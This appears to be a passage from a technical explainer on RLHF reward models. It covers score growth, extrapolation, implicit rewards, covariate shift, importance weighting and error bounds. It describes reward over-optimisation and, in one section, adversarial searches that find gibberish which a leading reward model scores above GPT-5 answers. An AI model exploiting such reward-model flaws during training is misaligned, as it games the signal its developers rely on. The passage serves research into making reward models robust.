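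Larger weights therefore don't imply worse rankings of familiar examples, but they do magnify the model's remaining errors, such as the bonus for a fiftieth reassuring phrase. The weights also grow slowly. Each tenfold increase in training adds the same amount, so a developer who trains for three epochs instead of one shouldn't expect this effect to triple the weights. Soudry and colleagues show that Adam needn't converge to the same direction as plain gradient descent. Their theorem explains why scores tend to spread apart, but it can't be used to predict the final weights of a real reward model.

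### Where the growth appears in a language model

Hong and colleagues looked for this growth in reward models built from Llama and Qwen. They took 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by 17 language models, and had an existing reward model called ArmoRM choose the winner of each pair. After a first round of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, they trained each model for one epoch and measured the parts of its score separately. Ignoring any constant, the score w·h equals

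‖w‖ × ‖h‖ × cos ψ,

where ‖w‖ is the norm of the scalar head, ‖h‖ is the norm of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them.

The head barely changed in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained from four random seeds. Its norm stayed between about 0.98 and 1.005, close to its initial value of 1. The hidden states changed a great deal, and the distance between the winner's and the loser's, ‖h_w − h_l‖, grew over the epoch. The distribution of this distance also became wider and right-skewed, with some pairs ending up much further apart than average.

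Hong and colleagues argue that the head stays steady because its gradient stays small. The gradient's size is (1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) × ‖h_w − h_l‖. At the start of training, the first factor is large but the two hidden states are close together. Later, the hidden states are far apart, but the first factor has shrunk because the model ranks most pairs confidently.

The length of the run may be an equally good explanation. At 128 pairs per batch, one epoch is 400 updates, and the learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models was 0.000003. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. If the run used Adam, a head weight could move by only about 0.001 in total, compared with a typical starting size of about 0.02, so the head could barely grow. The billions of parameters in the earlier layers each moved just as little, but together they could shift the hidden states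 considerably. In Soudry and colleagues' image classifier, which trained for thousands of epochs, the last layer did grow.

Some differences between responses influence training more than others. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for the head's gradient and shows that the distance between hidden states also limits the size of updates to the rest of the network. Among pairs for which the model's prediction was about equally wrong, those whose hidden states were farther apart produced larger gradients.

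A reward model learns little from a pair that differs by a subtle error, such as a correct program and a copy with one wrong variable, because the two responses have nearly the same hidden state. It learns much more from a refusal paired with a cheerful answer, whose hidden states differ greatly. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances between hidden states and the weakest gradients. When Xie and colleagues rescaled the loss to offset the effect of distance, accuracy on those pairs rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, averaged over five seeds, and accuracy in the other categories changed by about half a point or less.

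If reassuring phrases shift the hidden state more than a wrong washing temperature does, the model will learn about the phrases first. Xie and colleagues warn that reward models may overemphasise superficial differences for this reason. They measured gradient sizes and accuracy but did not test whether the rescaled model favoured any particular style less, so the link to style is an inference. They also trained with stochastic gradient descent. Adam would rescale the combined update from a batch, but the most distant pairs would still contribute most.

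Hong and colleagues go further and conclude that excessive spread in the hidden-state norms is the main source of over-optimisation. They use that term for a reward model that improves on familiar data while stalling or getting worse on new prompts and on responses from new models, not for a policy that exploits the reward model. To test this, they changed the loss and used Kendall's τ to measure how well each reward model's ranking agreed with ArmoRM's on new prompts answered by new models. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

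| Training loss | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 0.587 | 0.609 |
| Extra push to separate winners and losers | 0.556 | 0.585 |
| Hinge loss, which stops pushing once the lead is large enough | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| Scores divided by their joint size | 0.528 | 0.551 |

The extra push made agreement worse in both models, as Hong and colleagues predicted. The hinge loss made no real difference to Llama and lowered the result for Qwen, although it should have helped. Dividing the scores by their size, which removes any advantage from making them larger, gave the worst agreement. A penalty that keeps scores centred on zero did improve agreement. Hong and colleagues infer that the size of the hidden state carries useful information and needs gentle control. The table is consistent with that inference, but it doesn't show that the spread of norms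 is the main cause, because each of these losses also changes other aspects of training.

The norms also varied little, from about 174 to 186 in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from about 90.8 to 92.8 in the Llama model of the same size. If the angle stays the same, making a hidden state 2% longer changes the score by only 2%, so the large differences in score must come mostly from the angle. Two hidden states can move apart without either becoming longer. For example, two vectors of length 180 that are 20 units apart differ in direction by only about six degrees.

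### What "without bound" means

On separable data, the loss places no upper limit on a reward model's scores, because for any finite set of scores, some set of larger scores fits the labels better.

A linear scorer's output rises in proportion to the feature z, so it has no upper limit. The same can be true of a ReLU network. Along any straight line through its inputs, the network's output has a finite number of bends, and after the last one the score changes at a constant rate. If that rate is positive, the score rises without limit as the input moves further along the line.

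A finished transformer's score, by contrast, has a maximum, because the model accepts only texts of limited length written with a finite vocabulary, and there are finitely many of these. This limit is too loose to be informative, but the architecture sets a tighter one. Llama and Qwen models end with a normalisation layer, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant called a gain. After the division, a hidden state with H entries has a norm of at most √H, which is about 45 when H is 2,048. This holds for any text, whether it contains 50 reassuring phrases or 5,000. The gains and the head then multiply these entries by fixed numbers, so the score is also limited.

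Such a layer would produce the nearly constant norms that Hong and colleagues measured. Their figures also give an estimate of the ceiling on scores. The cosine can't exceed 1 and the head's norm is about 1, so a response whose hidden-state norm is in the measured range can score at most about 187 in the Qwen model and about 93 in the Llama model. An unfamiliar response could score somewhat higher if it had unusually large entries where the gains are large. Further training could also raise the ceiling, because the normalisation layer doesn't limit the gains or the head's weights.

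Ordinary scores are far from these values. When Hong and colleagues trained a policy against the Qwen reward model, the average score rose from about 1 to about 3. With a hidden-state norm of 180, a score of 3 puts the hidden state about 89 degrees from the head's direction. Turning it to 80 degrees would produce a score of about 31. The normalisation layer keeps the hidden state from getting longer, but it doesn't stop an unusual text from turning it towards the head's direction.

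The bonus of 9.5 points for 50 reassuring phrases would be well below either ceiling. That policy training run used a KL coefficient β of 0.05, at which a 9.5-point lead multiplies a response's odds under the ideal policy by e¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁸². The reward model's errors can therefore dominate the ideal policy long before any score approaches its maximum.

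## Do reward models really give high scores to unfamiliar responses?

The runaway bonus for reassuring phrases came from a linear formula, but real reward models are deep networks. Research on neural networks has found that, outside the training data, the output of some networks continues along a straight line, so it can keep rising, while the output of others drifts towards a constant. If reward models' scores always drifted towards a constant, unfamiliar responses would all get much the same score, and a policy could not gain much by searching among them.

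### Straight lines beyond the data

Along any line through its input space, a ReLU network's output eventually changes at a constant rate. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this usually happens close to the training data. They trained feedforward networks (plain stacks of layers, without a language model's attention) on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs beyond the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.

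Their theorem describes an input at distance t from the origin in direction v that moves a further distance h in the same direction. As t grows, the change in the output approaches β_v h, where β_v is a fixed slope for that direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, trained with squared error and infinitesimally small steps, but the experiments showed the same behaviour at other depths, widths and learning rates.

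A straight line is the right answer if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the network then learns the function everywhere, provided that the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one feature constant in the training data, or allowed some features to take only positive values, the networks extrapolated badly even though the target was linear. A photo collection that shows camels only in deserts fails the same condition, because it lacks some combinations of animal and background. Preference data also lack some combinations, such as longer answers without extra caveats.

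The straight lines depend on the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of tanh or sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, approach a constant exponentially fast as the input grows. Language models mostly use GELU and its relatives, which are smooth versions of the ReLU. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, but a network of them can grow in both directions if some units rise to the right and others to the left. This happened when Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network of 64 GELU units to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Its output was about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. The correct value is 40,000 in both cases, so a straight line can also badly underestimate. A sigmoid network trained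 on the same task levelled off at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

### Drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something quite different for inputs with many dimensions, such as photographs. They compared each network's predictions with what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimises average training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, and for a network trained with squared error to predict people's ages, it is the average age.

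They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Photographs with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | Sketches and other artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome (product pictures) | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| SkinLesionPixels (skin images) | Patients from other countries |
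| UTKFace (faces) | Blurred faces |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the optimal constant. This held for three loss functions, and for convolutional networks and a transformer.

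Only one of the eight datasets contains text, and it provides the weakest evidence. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident about inputs they get wrong, so those predictions would probably have been closer to the constant even if the reviews had been familiar.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by what happens inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the activation function. After training, the matrices respond mainly to the few directions that the training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input has less of its representation in those directions, so the multiplication produces a smaller result. The next layer shrinks it further, and by the last layers the biases largely determine the output. The output computed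 from the late layers' biases alone came close to the optimal constant. The researchers saw the same shrinkage in a larger ImageNet model and in small networks with and without normalisation layers.

There were two exceptions, both relevant to reward models. The first was a set of adversarial inputs, images of handwritten digits altered to mislead a classifier. The network's representations of these images were larger than those of ordinary digits at every layer, and its predictions were farther from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the optimisation that produced the images had aligned them with the network's weights.

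The second exception occurred without an adversary. Blurring the faces moved the predicted ages towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them, and more noise raised them further. The researchers guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise, like the 50 reassuring phrases in the linear reward model example, supplied a familiar cue in an amount that never occurred in training.

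### Which pattern should a reward model follow?

Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. Outputs diverge if the network has few input dimensions, no normalisation layers and no limit on its output. They level off if a softmax confines the output to probabilities, if normalisation layers limit the internal values, or if the input has so many dimensions that the output for a distant input depends on little more than the biases.

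A reward model doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its input has many dimensions and its base model has normalisation layers, so its scores can't rise forever. But its output is a raw score rather than a probability, and the upper limit is far above ordinary scores. A network in the settling group can therefore still make very large errors.

How an input differs from the training data probably matters as much as the architecture. Xu and colleagues moved inputs along a fixed direction, which amounts to exaggerating whatever the network already responds to. Most of Kang and colleagues' shifts instead weakened those cues or replaced them with ones that barely affect the network. A single network can behave both ways, as the age predictor did with noise and blur. We would then expect a reward model to respond to random text as the age predictor did to blurred faces, and to text that piles up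 rewarded features as it did to noisy ones.

### The level of the constant

Even if a reward model's scores settle at a constant, that constant could be high or low. Kang and colleagues didn't study comparisons, so what follows is derived from their definition and the Bradley–Terry loss, not from experiments.

Suppose a reward model ignores its input and gives every response the same score c. Its loss on every pair is

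−log σ(c − c) = −log σ(0) = −log ½ = log 2,

whatever the value of c, and even if c varies from prompt to prompt. Squared error on ratings would have a unique best constant, the average rating, but the pairwise loss has no preferred level for a reward model to fall back to.

Classifiers have a similar ambiguity, since adding the same number to every class's output doesn't change the probabilities. Kang and colleagues note that all the best constants for a classifier represent the same distribution, so the ambiguity is harmless. It would also be harmless for a reward model if both responses in a pair were unfamiliar, because the predicted preference would be 50% whatever the value of c. But during policy training, unfamiliar responses are compared with familiar ones, so the fallback level matters in the same way as k, the unknown constant in the scores of C and D.

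The constant b in the score w·h + b also cancels from every comparison, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its initial value. Biases in earlier layers change during training, but no comparison pushes them towards a particular overall score level.

In models such as Llama and Qwen, the final normalisation layer restores the hidden state to roughly its usual length, so shrinkage in earlier layers would not by itself shrink the score. An unfamiliar response would score close to b only if its hidden state were nearly at right angles to the head w. With b at zero, that score would be close to zero. Whether that is a good score depends on the scores of familiar answers, whose overall level the comparisons don't determine either.

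A penalty that centres the scores, like the one Eisenstein and colleagues used, would make zero the best constant score. But zero would also be the average score of the training responses, so if the model fell back to zero on an unfamiliar response, that response would score the same as a typical familiar one. A developer would presumably want gibberish to score lower.

### Reward models without a separate head

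For one kind of reward model, in a simplified setting, theory gives a more definite answer. A policy that DPO has trained on comparisons can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

so a response scores well if training has made it more probable. An explicit reward model has a scalar head. Developers can build both kinds from the same language model, comparisons and loss.

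Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model doing better in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

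*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that implicit reward models can learn to recognise correct solutions to a puzzle without being able to produce them. The puzzle was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start, which is much harder than checking a proposed route. The implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route. This is evidence against the natural explanation that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

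Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a training step on one pair affects the score of another response. They assume for the analysis that the hidden states stay fixed. In an explicit model, the step changes the other response's score in proportion to h·(h_w − h_l), where h, h_w and h_l are the hidden states of that response, the winner and the loser. The score rises if the response resembles the winner more than the loser, whatever words it contains. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the exact tokens match. Training on the winner can lower the score of a paraphrase, because raising the probability of the winner's words can lower the probability of other words that fit the same context.

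They prove a stronger result for one-token responses. If neither of two tokens appears in the training comparisons, the gap between their implicit rewards never changes during training. The gap starts at zero because the policy and the reference model are identical before training, so the two rewards stay equal and the model ranks the tokens no better than chance. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the tokens' hidden states reflect the relevant difference.

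An experiment with full sentences produced an even larger contrast. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written versions of each. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, reversing almost all of them.

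Results on ordinary preference data were less one-sided. The table gives average accuracy for six language models.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
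| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models were ten points ahead in one case, and both kinds did about as well as guessing in the other. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for the implicit models' advantage on mathematics and code. A separate head helps with new wording, but it doesn't make a reward model reliable on unfamiliar responses in general.

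These tests also omit the comparison that matters most here, between unfamiliar and familiar responses. Each one measures whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses from the same unfamiliar dataset. A model could get every pair right and still score both responses in each pair far above any familiar answer.

### Scoring every possible word

The one-word test that revealed Gemma's leaning toward "Love" and Llama's toward "Freedom" comes from an earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). That paper used the test more broadly, on ten public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, most of them near the top of RewardBench. The test covers every token in a model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Many of these tokens are fragments of words or code that nobody would offer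 as an answer.

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. For a 3-billion-parameter model built on Llama, the average score was −6.8 and the standard deviation was 1.6. Its top token, "freedom", scored 3.4, more than six standard deviations above the average. Its lowest token, a piece of programming code, scored about three standard deviations below the average.

The average score ranged from −30.4 to +16.6 across models. Two versions of a Skywork reward model, both built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma, averaged −30.4 and −9.3. Such variation would be expected if the training loss doesn't set the overall level of the scores. It isn't proof, because the models also use different scales, and an average of −30 could still be high if sensible full-sentence answers to the same prompt scored −40.

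Christian and colleagues found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they allowed for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" prompt, and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. That fits the idea that unfamiliar text usually gets a low score. But some rare words also scored very high. A small Gemma-based model gave one of its highest scores to "sonder", a word that a writer invented in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Sonder" was also among the few words that scored well as both the best and the worst thing ever.

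The top-ranked answers were just as strange when they were whole concepts. The researchers took more than 7,000 items from a website where visitors vote on which of two things ranks higher, and used the reward models to score each item as the single greatest thing. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. One ranked "Sports bra" first, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book from 1979. Every model's full ranking still had a moderate positive correlation with the visitors' votes.

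The search also covered short strings of tokens. For the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE", already a top-scoring single token, scored about 4.6 on its own and 9.0 with two asterisks on each side. Many of the highest-scoring short strings were ungrammatical.

### Random gibberish and optimised gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about long responses. It mainly tested Skywork's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter reward model, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, but also tested its Qwen3-based counterpart. For 100 prompts, it compared answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 with strings of random tokens and with gibberish from two searches for high scores.

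| Response | Llama: average score | Llama: share above GPT-5 | Qwen: average score | Qwen: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Gibberish, first search | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, second search | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama model, random text averaged about 21 points less than the GPT-5 answers, which corresponds to a predicted chance of less than one in a billion that a labeller would prefer it. The optimised gibberish averaged as much as 26 points more than the GPT-5 answers. The reward model's prediction that people would prefer this gibberish to GPT-5's answers was therefore even more confident than its prediction that they would reject random text.

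Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has no general tendency to score unfamiliar text highly, and their results support this. The pattern matches Kang and colleagues' results with images, where ordinary corruptions moved predictions towards a constant and adversarial changes moved them away from it.

But the scores don't support a single fallback level. Before the second search began to improve its strings, they were also gibberish and averaged −18.15 on the Llama model. Random tokens averaged −3.42 on the same prompts. If scores for unfamiliar text reverted to a constant, these two averages should have been about the same, but they differ by almost 15 points. Prompt-dependent offsets can't explain the gap, because the prompts were identical. Both kinds of text score low, but the reward model evidently still responds to something in them.

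These searches were deliberate attacks, and the strings they found are nothing like what a policy produces early in training. Their scores show how badly wrong the reward model can be, but they don't measure how often a policy will produce such text during training. Developers can add known examples of such text to the reward model's training data, which is called adversarial training.

Testing a reward model only on random unfamiliar text would falsely reassure a developer. When Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model, none of the 800 random strings outscored the corresponding GPT-5 answer. If the strings are treated as independent samples, this implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.4% of all random strings would outscore it. But with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁴⁶⁰ different strings of 2,048 tokens, the length they used. If only one string in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰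 outscored GPT-5, about 10⁴⁶⁰ such strings would exist, but random sampling would almost certainly never find one, and the average score of random strings would still be about −3.

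## How far does covariate shift explain the errors?

Ordinary policy training changes the responses while the reward model stays the same, even though nobody is searching for high-scoring gibberish. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. For a model trained on inputs x with labels y, it means that new inputs come from a different distribution, so p_new(x) ≠ p_train(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y | x), stays the same.

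For a reward model, an input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the response that a person prefers. Policy training changes which responses turn up. It doesn't change people, who would presumably still choose cold water over a hot wash for the wine stain just as often as before. (If their tastes changed, or the developer hired labellers with other tastes, p(y | x) would change too, which is a different problem.)

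Covariate shift causes errors if the reward model can't represent people's judgements exactly, or if it had too few examples to learn them. A model that had learned the right preference probability for every possible pair would be just as accurate after the shift.

### When no available reward model is exactly right

In the example of reassuring phrases, readers' true value for a response with z phrases is 0.25z − 0.02z², which no straight line can match. The best line for responses with 0 to 3 phrases rises by 0.19 per phrase. If the responses contained 10 to 13 phrases instead, the total in a pair, z₁ + z₂, would average 23, and the best line would fall by about 0.21 per phrase (0.25 − 0.02 × 23). Unlimited data from either range would still produce that range's slope. Scoring responses from a policy that has moved to 10 phrases requires the second slope.

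Ackermann and colleagues make the general argument. With unlimited comparisons of the initial model's responses, reward model training finds the parameters θ° that minimise the average loss on those responses. The best parameters for scoring the current policy's responses are θ*, which minimise the average loss on that policy's responses. By definition, θ° can't have a lower loss than θ* on these responses. If no parameters are exactly right, the two losses are typically equal only at the first update, when the policy is still the initial model. Later updates still use scores from θ° instead of θ*, so policy training may never reach the best policy, however many comparisons and updates the developer uses.

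It isn't clear how much this matters for large networks, which can represent far more than a straight line. If a network could represent people's judgements exactly, unlimited comparisons from the initial model would be enough to learn them everywhere, since the softmax gives every response some probability. But with 100,000 comparisons, a shortage of examples may cause more error than any limit on what the network can represent.

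### Correcting the fit with importance weights

Instead of paying people to compare the current policy's responses, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels with importance weights, a correction that Hidetoshi Shimodaira published in a statistics journal in 2000. Each old pair counts in proportion to how much more often the current policy would produce it. With π for the current policy and π₁ for the initial model, the weight on a pair is

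w = [π(y_w | x) π(y_l | x)] / [π₁(y_w | x) π₁(y_l | x)].

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l. Both cancel because the method relies on the covariate shift assumption, which treats them as the same before and after the shift. If the policy now produces one response four times as often and the other response half as often, the pair gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The weighted loss averaged over the initial model's pairs equals the ordinary loss averaged over the current policy's pairs.

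If the policy has moved only as far as responses with two or three reassuring phrases, the weights remove the pairs with fewer phrases. The slope of the fitted line then falls from 0.19 to 0.15, exactly the value of the third phrase. At 50 phrases, however, the reweighted line still gives a score of 7.5, but the true value is −37.5.

Ideally the developer would retrain the reward model after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 training samples in their language experiments. They compute new weights, retrain on the same labels, and continue training the policy. They then measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial model.

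The first test of reweighting, with retraining every 200,000 samples, used a toy problem where an action is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to fit the bumps. Ordinary training raised the true reward and then lowered it, while reweighting came close to the best policy in three rounds. This test favours reweighting, since the theory predicts the largest benefit when the reward model is too simple.

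The language experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model served as the gold reward and was also used to measure how often the final policy's responses beat a reference response.

| Task and policy | Initial model | Ordinary policy training | Three rounds with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
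| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and about three points for the chatbot. Only the first row averages several random seeds. In a further test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, and the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. So the improvement doesn't depend on the gold model used in the other tests.

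It is much less certain that the importance weights caused this result, because the retrained reward model was trained on almost the same mixture of data as the first one. Raw weights vary so widely that Ackermann and colleagues replaced each ratio w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and then raised that to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore about 1.002, and a pair that the current policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce still gets a weight of about 0.90.

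Ablations that switched on parts of the method separately support the same conclusion. On summaries, with the 1-billion-parameter model and one seed, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. Neither ablation retrained the reward model with equal weights, so part of the remaining four points may have come from switching to a fresh reward model with somewhat different errors. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method did.

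### Why weights fail where examples are missing

Full-strength weights would have been unusable for a policy that had moved far from the data. For example, a kind of response might have a probability of one in a million under the initial model and one half under the policy, with all other responses in the same proportions as before. A dataset of 100,000 pairs would contain an average of 0.2 responses of this kind, and there is an 82% chance that it would contain none.

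Suppose the policy now puts about half its probability on a kind of response that the training data lacks. Every response in the data is then about half as probable under the policy as under the initial model. Each pair gets a weight of about 0.25, the product of the ratios for its two responses. Because all the weights are equal, the reweighted reward model is the same as the old one.

If exactly one response of this kind appears, its ratio is 500,000 and its partner's is 0.5, so their pair gets a weight of 250,000. The other 99,999 pairs have a combined weight of about 25,000. That one pair's label therefore counts ten times as much as all the others combined, and it may come from a careless labeller. The weighted loss is correct on average over many hypothetical datasets, but it can be far off on the one dataset the developer has.

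Ackermann and colleagues' error bound reflects this, since it grows in direct proportion to the largest weight. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023), a paper on machine learning for protein design, describes the same problem: the more the two distributions differ, the more the weights vary across the training data. Flattening the weights reduces this variation by removing most of the correction.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, avoid the ratio by measuring how far responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other (the Wasserstein distance), which makes sense even if the distributions don't overlap. They train the network to learn preferences from labelled text while making its hidden states for labelled and unlabelled text hard to tell apart. Transferring English preferences to Korean, Thai and Chinese this way raised accuracy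 from 62.1% to 66.1%.

Under their bound, the error on new text is at most the error on the old text plus K/2 times the distance between the two, where K is the steepest rate at which the score can change. For the linear model, with a slope of 0.19 and a move from an average of 1.5 phrases to 50, the second term is about 4.6. The error is a probability and can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. A bound of this type also helps only if people's preferences carry over between similar responses, and in the phrase example they reverse after the sixth phrase.

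### A limit on the error, and when it is informative

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on how much the shift can magnify the reward model's errors. Both the true reward and the learned reward lie between 0 and 1 in their analysis. Let e be the learned reward minus the true reward for a response, and let w now be the ratio of a single response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. The policy's average error can be written as an average over the training data:

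average of e under the policy = average of w·e over the data ≤ √(average of w²) × √(average of e²).

Tang and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that the error in expected reward is at most the coverage coefficient, C(θ), times the root-mean-square training error. Here θ now stands for the policy's parameters. C(θ) equals 1 if the policy and the data have the same distribution, and it grows as the two distributions diverge.

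For the one-in-a-million kind of response, the average of w² is

0.5²/0.000001 + 0.5²/0.999999 ≈ 250,000,

so C(θ) is about 500. A training error of 0.05 would then permit an error of 25 in the expected reward. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound says nothing. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the developer would need a training error below 0.0002.

The bound exaggerates the possible error in this example, but the error could still be large. If the reward model overrated every response of the rare kind by one point, that would add only 0.000001 to the mean squared training error, which is 0.0025 when the root-mean-square error is 0.05. But half the policy's responses would be of this kind, so the model would overstate the policy's expected reward by about 0.5.

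The bound is more informative for smaller shifts. If a kind of response goes from 10% of the data to 50% of the policy's output, C(θ) is about 1.7, so a training error of 0.05 allows an error of up to 0.08. Best-of-n has an average w² of n²/(2n − 1) if no scores tie, so C is about 2.9 for the best of 16 and 22 for the best of 1,000. A policy can make one rare kind of response far more probable and still have a moderate KL divergence. The policy with the one-in-a-million responses has a KL divergence of 6.2 nats, close to the 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000, but its C is 500.

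Tang and colleagues also separate changes in prompts from changes in responses, and show that C(θ) is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a response coefficient. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the prompts in use, the prompt coefficient is about 1.4. A developer can reduce the prompt coefficient by labelling more coding questions, without changing the policy.

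In practice a developer can't calculate the bound, because the training error depends on the level of the scores, which pairwise labels don't determine. A large C(θ) also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the network's inductive bias may happen to make it score the rare responses well. But the training data provide almost no evidence that it does.

### When the fitted reward leads to a bad policy

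Scarce examples can make a policy fail even if the reward model has the right form. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so only the weights must be estimated. They prove that the estimates converge in the directions in which the compared responses differ, at a rate proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons. They also construct a case with four possible responses in which the policy fails no matter how large n is.

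| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The true weights are −1 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, and a₄ is the best response. The data contain n − 1 comparisons of a₁ with a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The only evidence about the first feature is a single comparison of a₂ with a₃. Although a₃ is better, there is a 27% chance that the labeller prefers a₂. If that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a₁ or a₂ gets the highest score. A policy that always picks the top-scoring response then loses at least one point compared with a₄. The theorem shows that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

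The construction is somewhat artificial, because only one comparison involves the first feature, however large n grows. If such comparisons made up a fixed share of the data, a larger dataset would eventually correct the weight. But the construction fairly describes what happens when a developer keeps adding comparisons of a kind that was already plentiful.

The same data are good enough for a more cautious policy. Zhu and colleagues use an approach called pessimism, which subtracts a larger penalty from a response's score when the comparisons cover its features poorly. The penalty on a₄ shrinks as n grows, because its score depends only on the well-measured second feature, while the penalties on a₁ and a₂ stay large. With these penalties, the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. In general, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires the data to cover the good policy but not every bad response.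 It also assumes that the features are known and fixed. For nonlinear reward functions, their bound on the estimation error includes a term that doesn't disappear as n grows.

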